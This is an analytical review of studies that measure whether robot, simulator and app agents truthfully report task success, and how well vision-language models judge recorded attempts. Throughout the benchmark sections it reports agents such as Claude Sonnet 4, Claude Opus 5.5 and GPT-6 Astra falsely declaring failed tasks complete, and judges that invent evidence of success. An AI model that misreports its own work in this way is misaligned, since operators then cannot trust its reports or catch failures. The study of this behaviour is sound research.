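|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 291 | 105 | 49 | 68% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 458 | 451 | 225 | 67% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 350 | 277 | 165 | 63% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 303 | 255 | 219 | 54% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 289 | 125 | 153 | 45% | 0.59 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 286 | 271 | 353 | 43% | 0.67 |
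| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking mode | 190 | 162 | 260 | 38% | 0.74 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 176 | 120 | 198 | 38% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 176 | 157 | 302 | 34% | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 160 | 154 | 650 | 19% | 0.53 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Gemini's claims of success were true about twice as often. Most of that difference comes from Gemini's higher success rate in these episodes, 52% against 20%. When the models failed, Gemini claimed success more often than GPT-5.4 did, 54% of the time against 43%.

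However, GPT-5.4's figures may be too favorable because they do not count its state words as claims. If all of those words were counted as claims of success, only about 26% of its claims would be true.

Claude Sonnet 4's balanced accuracy of 0.53 is barely better than guessing. InternVL's claims were true slightly more often than Gemini's, but it claimed success in only 36% of the episodes where it had succeeded, so its claims are of limited use for knowing when a task is done.

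### When the claims came

For each false success, Chen and colleagues looked up how much progress the agent had made when it reported success. Progress runs from 0 to 1 and combines the parts of the goal, such as the distance to the object and whether its state has changed. Depending on the model, the agent had made exactly zero progress in 65% to 88% of false successes. The share for Claude Sonnet 4 was 88%, or about 570 episodes. False successes with progress above 0.75 were rare or absent.

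Near misses therefore explain few of the false successes. An agent that stops 1.7 metres from a chair and reports success has failed by a margin that is hard to see in an image. Such a failure would still register as substantial progress, and most false successes did not.

An agent can make zero progress despite a good deal of effort, because the measure only tracks whether the house is closer to the goal state. In pixel grounding, where the goal is to click on the right object, an agent that clicks on the wrong one and believes it has finished would probably still have zero progress. In view search, an agent might explore several rooms without bringing the object into view.

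Chen and colleagues consider two explanations for these claims. The model may misjudge the state of the task, or it may use the report as a default way to end an episode when it can't find a next step. They can't distinguish the two from behaviour alone. The second explanation is plausible for Claude Sonnet 4, which reported about equally often after success and failure and averaged only 6.8 steps per episode. But "fail" would also have ended the episode, so the second explanation doesn't by itself account for why the model reported "success".

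When agents correctly reported success, they did so quickly, with each of the ten models averaging between 0.9 and 1.9 steps from first meeting the goal to reporting it. These averages exclude episodes in which the agent never reported, and some families allow only five steps, which limits the possible delay. Still, if hesitation were the main cause of missed completions, one would expect more of the correct reports to be late.

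The models that failed to report mostly kept acting after they reached the goal. Most of InternVL3.5-38B's remaining actions were movements around the house, and Qwen3-VL-32B and MiMo-Embodied-7B behaved similarly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common action after reaching the goal was to report, and it failed to do so after only 4 of its 577 successes.

### Reading the state of an object

Chen and colleagues consider state verification the purest test of the final judgement. The microwave is in view and already open or closed when the episode starts, so the agent only has to look and answer. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time.

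When the state was observable at the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right answer in 113 of 119 episodes (95%), GPT-5.4 in 90 of 116 (78%), InternVL3.5-38B in 69 of 108 (64%) and Claude Sonnet 4 in 57 of 92 (62%). Not all of the errors were misperceptions, since at least 15 of InternVL's 39 came from episodes that ended without a report.

In one example with a closed microwave, Gemini and GPT-5.4 reported "closed" after two steps, while Doubao reported "open" from the same starting image. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it could not see a microwave, turned away from the microwave, moved forward and then reported that a blue microwave was closed. "Closed" was correct, but the program counted a false report because it determined that the target's state was no longer observable.

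The answer format can also largely determine the score. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model tuned for robots, kept the object observable in 94.4% of episodes but scored zero on *B*. It answered only "success" or "fail", so its score doesn't measure whether it could tell an open door from a closed one.

State verification involves no movement or object handling and little of the difficulty of timing. It also doesn't involve the agent's own actions, so it differs from judging whether one has finished a task. Gemini read the state of objects almost perfectly but claimed success in more than half of the tasks that it failed. Its false claims of success therefore cannot be mainly due to misreading clearly visible objects. Gemini may instead have had worse views of the objects, failed to look again after an action, or assumed that a command worked.

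### Telling the agent that an action failed

A robot can often detect that its path is blocked or that an object is out of reach. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two yes-or-no signals after each action. "Too far" marked an attempt to act on an object from more than 1.5 metres away, and "path blocked" marked a movement that an obstacle prevented. Neither signal showed whether the task was complete. The changes below are in percentage points.

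| Model | Change in *W* | Change in *B* | Change in false reports | Change in no reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.3 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −15.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking mode | +4.0 | +1.4 | +4.1 | −5.0 |
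| MiMo-Embodied-7B | +3.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +2.6 | +3.0 | +1.5 | −8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Four models improved by at least 12 points on *B*, and the other six by 3 points or less. Chen and colleagues conclude that feedback helps when a model's reports already follow the state of the task, because the model then reports the extra goals it reaches. They argue that in the other models, the reporting problem remains even when the actions improve.

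A simpler explanation for much of this pattern is that stronger models may make better use of any additional information. The four models that gained most also had the highest *B* to begin with, and they gained the most on *W* as well. The smaller changes are also hard to interpret. When Chen and colleagues ran the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B twice under identical conditions, its two *B* scores differed by about 5 points, more than the 1.4 points it gained with feedback. Most other open models varied by less than 2 points between runs.

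The best support for this view comes from InternVL. With feedback, the model ran into obstacles 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but it neither reached more goals nor reported more often. Getting stuck on furniture therefore does not seem to be why it fails to report.

Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.9 points, but its false reports fell by 23.0 points. Correct reports and silent endings rose by a combined 9.4 points, so the remaining 13.6 must have gone to episodes that ended with an honest admission of failure or after too many invalid actions. Chen and colleagues do not report the split. If most were admissions, two simple signals made the model considerably more honest, an improvement that *B* did not capture.

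The test also doesn't separate acting from judging as cleanly as intended. An agent that gets a "too far" signal after trying to open a refrigerator can use it to move closer, but can also infer from it that the refrigerator has not opened. Some of the improvement in reports could come from this extra evidence about the outcome rather than from better actions.

### How far the results apply

All of these results come from one simulator and one way of controlling the agent. That setup requires a report, and Chen and colleagues note that this requirement may itself cause errors that would not appear if the agent only had to stop. GPT-5.4's state words look like an example of such errors.

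Other details of the setup also affect scores. *Capek 0.5* (2026), which presents a vision-language model for robots, reports a later VIGIL test of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with thinking mode on. The model scored 37.4% on *W* and 28.8% on *B*, compared with 29.9% and 20.6% in the original study. Since the same model's scores differed by around 8 points, small differences between models tested in separate studies are weak evidence that one model is better.

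The Capek model is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with further training, some of it on judging the state of objects and the progress of tasks. It scored 38.6% on *W* and 32.2% on *B*, so reporting improved more than task completion. But its state verification score fell slightly, from 85.6% to 84.8%. Most of the gain came from pixel grounding, where *B* rose from 52.8% to 72.8%. Training on state judgements may have helped the model recognise a finished task, but the result could also reflect its other training, which included pointing at objects.

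*EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent's memory on two of VIGIL's eight families. It counted only *W* as success and left out the final report, although its team overlaps with the one that built the benchmark. Its results therefore don't show whether better memory also made the agent's reports more accurate.

VIGIL contains no impossible tasks, as the simulator checked that each one had a solution. The agent may answer "invalid", but that is never the intended answer. A "fail" report can correctly describe the state of the house at that moment, but it cannot show that the agent recognised an impossible task.

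The closed models had only one run each under the standard conditions, and most have since been superseded. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025 and GPT-5.4 from March 2026. Some newer models report failure much more often. In the robot tasks of *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed runs, although Claude Opus 5.5 still declared the task done in 56% of its failed runs.

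## Frontier models that control robots and state whether they succeeded

In CodeActionBench (Lyu and colleagues, September 2026), GPT-6 Astra admitted failure far more often than the models in VIGIL did. It admitted failure in 14 of its 20 failed attempts and falsely claimed success in three. But in RUIBench (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026), it declared the task complete in 71% of its failed attempts.

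### A yes-or-no claim and a hidden verifier

CodeActionBench has 25 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, such as stacking three bowls, hanging a mug on a rack or passing a microphone from one hand to the other. Each task starts from the same scene on every attempt. Lyu and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and harness and gave each three attempts per task. Of the 675 attempts, 184 succeeded.

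The agent works from colour images taken by cameras on the robot's head and wrists. It gets no depth readings or object positions, so it has to estimate where things are. It moves the arms with single commands or short Python programs that combine several. Unlike the agents in VIGIL's standard test, it learns whether each movement was completed, where the gripper ended up and whether the fingers are touching something. This feedback does not show whether the task is complete.

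The agent ends an attempt by calling "done" with a yes-or-no claim about whether it succeeded. It does this both when it has finished and when it cannot proceed. The hidden verifier then checks the outcome. In 21 tasks, the goal must hold at the end of the attempt, so an agent that builds a stack and then knocks it over has failed. In the other four, such as pressing a bell, the verifier checks whether an event occurred during the attempt.

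Each task also has two limits, one of 28 to 98 tool calls and one of 60 to 175 seconds of simulated time. An attempt that reaches either limit ends without a claim.

The instructions do not give the verifier's exact tolerances, so an agent could reasonably claim success after a near miss. Lyu and colleagues adjusted several instructions and checks to reduce such mismatches. Only six of the 491 failed attempts met every condition except a final one on the gripper.

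### What the three strongest configurations claimed

Lyu and colleagues analysed the claims of three configurations in detail. Astra ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line software for coding agents. Claude Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, and separately in a reference harness built for the benchmark.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
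|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful attempts** | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Claimed failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Made no claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Failed attempts** | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Admitted failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Made no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| **Share of success claims that were true** | 54 of 57 (95%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |

All three configurations almost always recognised success when they got to make a claim. They differed in what they claimed after a failure.

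Part of Astra's lead comes from succeeding at the tasks more often. If it had succeeded only as often as Opus did in the reference harness, but had kept its own rates of claiming success after successes and after failures, about 86% of its success claims would have been true. Better judgement therefore explains perhaps half of the gap between 73% and 95%, and the higher success rate explains the rest.

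The false-success rates are based on very few failed attempts. Astra failed 20 times, so three more false successes would have doubled its rate from 15% to 30%, close to the 34% for Opus in the reference harness. The attempts are also not independent, because each configuration tried each task three times in the same scene. Astra's failures came from ten tasks, and nine of those failures came from three tasks that it never solved. If it misread one of those scenes, it could easily have made the same mistake in all three attempts.

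### Attempts cut off by a limit

Every missing claim in the table comes from an attempt that reached a limit before the agent gave its verdict, so the rates depend on how one counts these attempts.

False successes made up 15% of all failures for Astra, 34% for Opus in the reference harness and 27% for Opus in Claude Code. Among only the failures in which the agent made a claim, the shares were 18% (3 of 17), 48% (13 of 27) and 48% (11 of 23). If every attempt that a limit cut off had instead ended in a false success, the shares of all failures would be 30%, 63% and 71%. That is unlikely, because an agent that is still working has probably not concluded that it is finished, though it might have done so a few steps later.

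The choice also changes the comparison between the two harnesses. Opus's false-success rate is somewhat lower in Claude Code when counted over all failures, but almost identical in both harnesses when counted only over failures that ended with a claim. Opus made fewer false claims in Claude Code because it more often ran out of time before making any claim. It used a median of 58 seconds of simulated time per attempt, against 45 seconds in the reference harness, and reached the time limit 19 times instead of 12.

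This suggests that the harness affected how often Opus reached a verdict more than which verdict it reached. With 27 and 23 claims to compare, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on the verdict. The harnesses differ in several ways, including how they manage older images and text, and the experiment did not vary these features one at a time.

The harness affected how many different tasks Opus could do more than how often it succeeded. Opus succeeded 37 times across 19 tasks in the reference harness, and 34 times across 14 tasks in Claude Code.

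Astra ran only in Codex CLI, so its results reflect the model and the harness together. Opus's verdicts were similar in two harnesses, which is some reason to attribute Astra's results to the model, but changing the harness could affect Astra more than it did Opus.

### The other six configurations

The remaining models all used the reference harness, and each ended most of its attempts without stating whether it had succeeded. In this table, correct claims include true claims of success and admissions of failure.

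| Model | Successful attempts, of 75 | Correct claims | False successes | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15 | 18 | 19 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 12 | 9 | 54 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 11 | 23 | 6 | 46 |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 55 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 13 | 7 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 70 |

The rate of false success claims over all failed attempts can be misleading when a model rarely makes a claim. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the nine configurations, falsely claiming success in one of 73 failed attempts, but it made only five claims in total. Of its 70 attempts without a claim, 69 reached a limit, and in the other it called "done" without giving the yes-or-no answer.

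Whether an agent reached the tool-call limit depended partly on how often it submitted programs, because a program counts as one tool call however many commands it contains. The two Opus configurations, Astra, and Gemini 3.6 Flash submitted most of their calls as programs and reached the limit in 6% of attempts, compared with 57% for the other five configurations.

Subtracting the three strongest configurations from the benchmark's totals leaves these six, which made 100 claims of success, 53 of them true. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than that average. It succeeded only 15 times and made 19 false claims, so at most 44% of its success claims were true. Qwen 3.8 Max was better at recognising failure. It made only six false claims, and at least 12 of its 23 correct claims must have been reports of failure, since it succeeded only 11 times.

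Across all nine configurations, 146 failed attempts ended with a claim. The agent claimed success in 74 of them and admitted failure in 72.

### The same models in other benchmarks

Bai and colleagues tested Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on 30 simulated tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, finding a fake coin with a balance and inserting a graphics card. They mainly wanted to learn how the choice of robot commands affects success, so they tested each agent with 13 sets of commands. An episode ended only when the agent declared the task done, gave up or hit a limit, even if it had already reached the goal.

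Bai and colleagues compared the agents' claims with the outcomes in 390 episodes per agent, one for each combination of task and command set. Converting their percentages into counts shows that both agents declared completion in every episode where they succeeded. But Opus 5.5 also declared it in 96 of its 117 failures (82%), and Astra in 78 of its 110 (71%). About 74% of Opus 5.5's completion claims were true, and 78% of Astra's.

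The table compares these figures with those from CodeActionBench and from *ICLWorld*, in which a simulated robot must follow an unusual rule that it learns from text or video. Each figure is the share of failed episodes in which the agent claimed success.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeActionBench | 15% | 34% and 27% | – |
| *ICLWorld* | 24% | – | 56% |
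| *RUIBench* | 71% | – | 82% |

Astra had the lower rate in every test, but the rates vary too much for a single figure to describe a model. The share of Astra's claims that were true fell from 95% in CodeActionBench to 78% in RUIBench. Its success rate cannot explain the drop, because it was almost the same in both (73% and 72%).

The form of the claim may be part of the explanation. CodeActionBench requires an explicit yes or no at the end, while *RUIBench* makes the agent choose between "done" and "give up". In one *RUIBench* episode, Astra had to line up dominoes so that they would topple onto a bell. It declared the task done, although it noted in its summary that "one blue domino fell during handling". In another, it declared the task done despite reporting that a chess knight was lying on its side. A yes-or-no question might have produced a more accurate answer in both cases.

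But *ICLWorld* also offered a choice between "done" and "give up", and Astra usually chose "give up" when it failed. Its failures may have been easier to notice, since only 15% of its failed robot runs earned any partial credit. The share was similar for Opus 5.5, at 16%, yet it declared 56% of its failed runs done. If these figures cover the same runs, Opus 5.5 declared at least 40% of its failed runs done without reaching a single milestone.

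Robot runs also succeeded much less often in *ICLWorld*, only about a quarter of the time. As a result, although Astra was far less likely to claim success after a failure in *ICLWorld* than in *RUIBench*, at most about 60% of its completion claims were true, compared with 78% in *RUIBench*.

### Why the agents missed visible failures

For many of the false claims in *RUIBench*, the agent's own camera images showed the failure, but the agent did not use them correctly. When Bai and colleagues gave the final images to a fresh copy of Astra, it identified 81% of Astra's false claims and 70% of Opus 5.5's on the 23 tasks whose outcome such images can show. The acting agents had usually declared completion without taking another look, but they already had new images because the system returned them after every reply that moved an arm.

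Opus 5.5 made fewer false claims of success when it wrote longer programs that could check the scene as they ran than when it issued one action at a time. Over 90 episodes with each method, it failed 22 times with programs and declared 19 of those failures done, compared with 27 of 38 failures with single actions. The share of failures it declared done was higher with programs (86% versus 71%), but this doesn't necessarily mean its judgement was worse, because programs may have prevented more of the failures that it would have recognised.

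Bai and colleagues also tried telling the agent when a grasp or placement had failed. The agent then declared 13 of 16 failed episodes done (81.2%), down from 14 of 16 (87.5%) without this feedback. When the system also retried failed actions automatically, the share fell to 75%, but the number of failed episodes rose to 20 and false claims rose to 15. These results provide little evidence that checking individual actions helps, and a robot can carry out every grasp correctly but still put the wrong object in the right place.

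In a test from *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026), Opus 5.5 had to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. It put in the tomato sauce and a bottle of ketchup, then declared the task finished while the soup was still on the table. Its prompt had told it to declare success only when the latest observation clearly showed the required result. The images were only 256 by 256 pixels, so the model may have misidentified the ketchup rather than failed to check. As in ALFWorld, the simulator ends each episode as soon as the task succeeds, so every declaration of success in this test is false.

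*From Language to Action* (2026) compared models' judgements of their own success with the state of a simulated world. Every model except Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes judged that it had succeeded when it had failed. Claude 4 Sonnet completed every trial, so it had no opportunity to make this error. In VIGIL, a harder test, it often failed and usually claimed success when it did.

Software agents can make the same error about as often. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, and found that false successes made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion.

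### Physical robots

There is much less evidence from physical robots. Bai and colleagues ran 650 episodes on a real robot arm, with a human operator judging success, but their rates of false completion come from simulation. They describe one false claim on the real arm, in which Opus 5.5 wrote a program that placed three dominoes without checking the distances between them and declared the task complete after five replies. When the operator tested the chain, only one domino fell, and it fell sideways. The model built a working chain on the same layout when it worked one action at a time, which took 27 replies.

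On the real arm, Astra succeeded 57% of the time and Opus 5.5 39%, both less often than in simulation. If each agent declared completion there after every success and after the same share of failures as in simulation, about 65% of Astra's claims and 44% of Opus 5.5's would be true. The actual shares could be higher or lower, because slipping grasps and camera errors may make failures on a real robot easier or harder to recognise.

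## Models shown a recording of an attempt and asked whether it succeeded

In the RUIBench experiments, a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra that saw only the final images recognised most of the failed attempts that the acting agents had declared complete. It had no robot to control and no history of attempting the task. Other studies do this on a much larger scale, giving a model the instruction and a recording of a finished attempt and asking whether the attempt succeeded. A wrong answer can come from poor images, a misreading of them or an unclear definition of success, but not from the difficulty of acting and judging at once.

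The best models correctly judge whether an attempt succeeded a little less than 80% of the time when the footage shows an unfamiliar robot, and can exceed 90% when the robot resembles those in their training data.

### Success as a question about a video

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, treated the problem as visual question answering. They showed eight frames to a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, an early vision-language model from DeepMind, and asked, for example, "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Its answers about a simulated house were close to chance until the researchers trained it on clips that people had labelled.

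After training, Flamingo's balanced accuracy was 83.4% on new attempts at familiar tasks. Human raters would reach about 88%, because they sometimes disagree with each other. On tasks absent from the training data, Flamingo's accuracy fell to 59.3%, and the accuracy of a detector designed specifically for the simulated house fell to 49.9%.

Du and colleagues also tested the models on recordings of a real robot arm inserting and removing gears. When they moved the camera to the other side of the basket, Flamingo's accuracy fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the task, while that of the specially built detectors fell by 12 to 48. These models are long out of date, but their 2026 successors also lose accuracy when the setting changes.

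### FailBench

Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench (September 2026) to test whether a model's verdicts stay accurate across robots and laboratories. It contains 2,197 attempts, including 1,176 failures, from 14 public collections, 12 recorded on real robots and two in simulation. About three quarters of the failures happened while a trained controller or a human operator was trying to do the task. For most of the rest, somebody staged the mistake or constructed the failure afterwards, for example by altering a successful recording.

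The models saw each attempt as a video, or as 32 evenly spaced frames if they could not process video. Two collections contain only images from the start and end of each attempt. The researchers compared each verdict with the label from the original collection.

The table gives balanced accuracy for 11 of the 13 models, leaving out two smaller versions of Qwen3-VL. The average covers 13 of the 14 collections, because the other contains only failures. The last two columns show the hardest collection, in which people used a robot arm to assemble small parts, and the easiest, in which people made deliberate mistakes with a robot arm.

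| Model | Type | Average | Assembly | Deliberate mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robotics | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
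| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robotics | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detector | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Gemini's narrow lead depends on giving each collection equal weight. When Navasardyan and colleagues pooled all the attempts instead, Gemma scored 0.76 and Gemini 0.74.

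Scores on single collections are much less certain than the averages. On a collection of bin-picking attempts, Gemini scored 0.89 and Gemma 0.67, but only 13 of the attempts were successes, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the score by almost 0.04.

Some apparent errors may also come from the labels, so a perfect score may be impossible. In a set of kitchen tasks, an attempt counts as failed if any frame carries an anomaly label, so an attempt in which the robot fumbled, recovered and finished the task could count as a failure. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the benchmark and replaced attempts whose labels were wrong or ambiguous, but they did not measure how well people do on the same recordings.

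The models often made different mistakes. The three strongest were all wrong on only 134 attempts, about 6% of the benchmark, so most recordings contain enough evidence for at least one of them to judge correctly. Combining them by majority vote still helped little, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.76 for the best single model in that test. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

### Movement and contact

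Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that models judge the outcome well when it is visible in the coarse movement of objects, but poorly when it depends on physical contact. For example, a peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that is fully inserted, and the difference may cover only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace.

Results from the assembly collection support this conclusion. No model scored above 0.60 in the main test, and most scored at or near 0.50. With 124 attempts, a score of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Gemma scored 0.61 on full images in a later run with slightly different settings, so the upper limit is not exactly 0.60, but it is clearly low.

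The collection also differs from the others in ways unrelated to contact. Its parts are small and belong to a specialised test board, and the researchers suggest a model may need to be familiar with the board to judge the result.

The evidence that models judge coarse movement well is weaker. The deliberate-mistakes collection has only 60 attempts, and a third of its failures are grasping errors, which also involve contact. Navasardyan and colleagues did not label each failure by the evidence needed to recognise it, but they report from the examples they read that models usually noticed when a robot handled the wrong object or one of the wrong colour. Models usually missed a slipping grasp, a gripper that closed on nothing, or an object released in the wrong place. A misplaced object is an error of position, so judging fine contact cannot be the only difficulty.

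### Failure detectors that scored below their base models

Five of the models in FailBench were trained specifically to recognise robot failures. Navasardyan and colleagues also tested the general model each was built from, using the same prompts and images, and all five specialised models scored lower than their base models. RoboReward-8B scored 0.619 and ViFailback-8B scored 0.587, while the Qwen model behind comparable versions of both scored 0.675. RoboFAC-7B scored 0.514, and its base model scored 0.555.

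The other two differences are too small to count as losses. FailSense-Calvin-3B and its base are both at chance. Guardian trails its base by only 0.002 overall, because its training helped on data of the same kind and hurt elsewhere. On the two collections from its own project, Guardian scored 0.74 and 0.85, against 0.58 and 0.56 for the base. On the other eleven, it averaged 0.596 and the base 0.639.

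RoboFAC-7B's developers had reported a much better result, an accuracy of 80.6%. But their test set contained 960 failures and 244 successes, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 79.7%. In FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures correctly and accepted only two of the 30 successes. Its balanced accuracy was therefore

½ (30/30 + 2/30) = 0.533.

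If the model kept these two rates on the original test set, its plain accuracy would be 81.1%, almost the published figure, so the same behaviour would produce both the published score and the near-chance score. ViFailback's test set has a similar problem, since 445 of its 500 attempts are failures.

### The lean towards success

RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B answered "failure" to almost everything, but Navasardyan and colleagues found the opposite tendency, toward answering "success", when they read the reasoning written by general models, mostly Gemma. In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma's reasoning still includes a verification step stating that the apple is clearly visible inside the bowl, and it judged the attempt a success.

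In another recording, a robot has to put grapes in a box. From one camera, the grapes appear to be between its jaws. Two other cameras show them still on the table, and the jaws never closed. Gemma had all three views but concluded that the robot was holding the grapes and judged the attempt a success. When a toy was left at the mouth of a drawer, Gemma considered whether it was inside, didn't resolve the question, and still judged the attempt a success.

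These cases show how a model can misjudge an attempt even when it has the right evidence, but not how often this happens. The researchers followed no fixed protocol and read only a small share of the errors. They state that nothing in this part of their work is statistically supported, though their abstract calls the bias "systematic".

The collection that contains only failures has 30 kitchen attempts. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 of them as failures, and Gemma recognised 22. Gemini therefore judged 60% of these failed attempts successful, many more than its overall accuracy would suggest. In a later run it recognised 17 failures, so the exact share is unreliable.

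*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 1,300 recorded attempts, shown as sequences of screenshots and actions, though the tasks were web and desktop tasks rather than embodied or game ones. All 14 model configurations were better at recognising successes than failures. They recognised 80% to 96% of the successes but only 34% to 78% of the failures. GPT-5 was the most balanced, recognising 86% of successes and 78% of failures.

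The judges' bias toward calling attempts successful persisted when the judge and the agent used different models, and the judges did not see text the agents had written, so a preference for a model's own writing cannot explain it. The bias was larger when the judge was weak or the agent was strong. Andrade and colleagues reduced it by having the judge describe a correct attempt before seeing the recording. With this change, GPT-5 recognised 87% of failures, so at least some of its earlier errors came from not applying what it already knew about the task.

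But models don't lean towards success in every test. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on generating robot videos, reports a test of GPT-5 on 100 real robot clips, half of them successes. GPT-5 recognised 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes. It therefore leaned towards failure here, although it had leaned towards success with screenshots. The tasks, images and instructions all differed between the two tests, so it isn't clear which of them reversed the lean. A developer who wants to correct for the lean first has to measure its direction in the intended setting.

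### Showing the model less of the picture

Cropping the image might help when the decisive detail occupies only a small part of it. Navasardyan and colleagues tested this by showing a model four frames and the instruction, and having it draw a box around the region that would show whether the attempt succeeded. A second model then judged the attempt from images cropped to that box. The researchers did not crop images from moving cameras, and they did not tell the first model whether the attempt had succeeded.

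With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised average balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It changed almost a fifth of all verdicts, correcting 223 and making 160 correct ones wrong. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0015), but the net gain is small relative to the number of verdicts changed.

About half of the net gain comes from a single simulated collection, where cropping corrected 58 verdicts and made 26 correct ones wrong. Across the other twelve collections, it corrected 165 and made 134 wrong, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.08). Leaving out the best result after the fact biases the comparison against the method, but the benefit on real robots is still less certain than it appears from the overall figure. On assembly, the score rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

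When Gemma judged the crops that Gemini had chosen, the average rose by a similar amount, from 0.768 to 0.787. Gemma scored 0.784 when the researchers left the images at full size and blacked out everything outside the box, but only 0.774 when they enlarged the crop to the original size. Cropping therefore seems to help by removing distractions, not by making small details easier to see. That may be why it helps so little with contact, where the small details are what make judging difficult.

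### How a detector can score 95% on one robot and 78% on others

In October 2026, independent researcher Josef Chen released RoboJev, a detector with a far higher headline score (Chen, 2026, *RoboJev*). Chen further trained an open model with 27 billion parameters on 52,598 recorded attempts. RoboJev receives ten frames and, where available, the final image from each additional camera, and returns a probability of success.

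On 268 new attempts with a small, inexpensive robot arm called the SO-101, RoboJev reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2%. Chen also tested it on 459 attempts from laboratories and robot setups that the robot-specific training had not covered. The table gives balanced accuracy for both sets, and for the 80 SO-101 attempts at two tasks not included in that training.

| Model | All SO-101 attempts | Two new SO-101 tasks | New laboratories and robots |
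|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 92.5% | 78.2% |
| Its base model, same images | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 96.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 96.3% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 88.8% | 74.4% |

RoboJev's training raised its accuracy by 7 points on the familiar robot but had no measurable effect on unfamiliar ones. Guardian shows a similar pattern in FailBench. The two studies therefore agree that special training helps when the new recordings resemble the training recordings. RoboJev's 78.2% on new laboratories and robots is also close to the 0.77 of FailBench's best model. The studies seem to conflict only if one compares RoboJev's best score with FailBench's average over many collections.

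The SO-101 test also seems easy. Four general models with no special training on it scored about 92% or 93%, although they saw only four frames. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.78 on the 300 attempts in FailBench that come from the same SO-101 collection.

Newer models probably explain some of this difference, and the choice of attempts may explain more of it. Navasardyan and colleagues kept only attempts by the most successful of the seven robot controllers in that collection, while the tests in *RoboJev* include all seven. A weak controller may never touch the object, and that failure is easy to recognise. Andrade and colleagues warn that poor agents can inflate a judge's score in this way.

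RoboJev may do worse in ordinary use than these results suggest. Josef Chen inspected the test sets while developing the model. In a third test, on videos from the robotics community, RoboJev judged 126 of 135 attempts correctly (93.3%), but this excludes 65 of the original 200 videos, whose outcome the human annotator found unclear. A detector in ordinary use would have to deal with such cases.

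RoboJev's probabilities are also less reliable on unfamiliar robots. The average gap between its probability and the actual success rate was 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and 15 percentage points in the new laboratories, where its probabilities were often too low. A developer who used the same probability threshold everywhere would reject successful attempts on a new robot.

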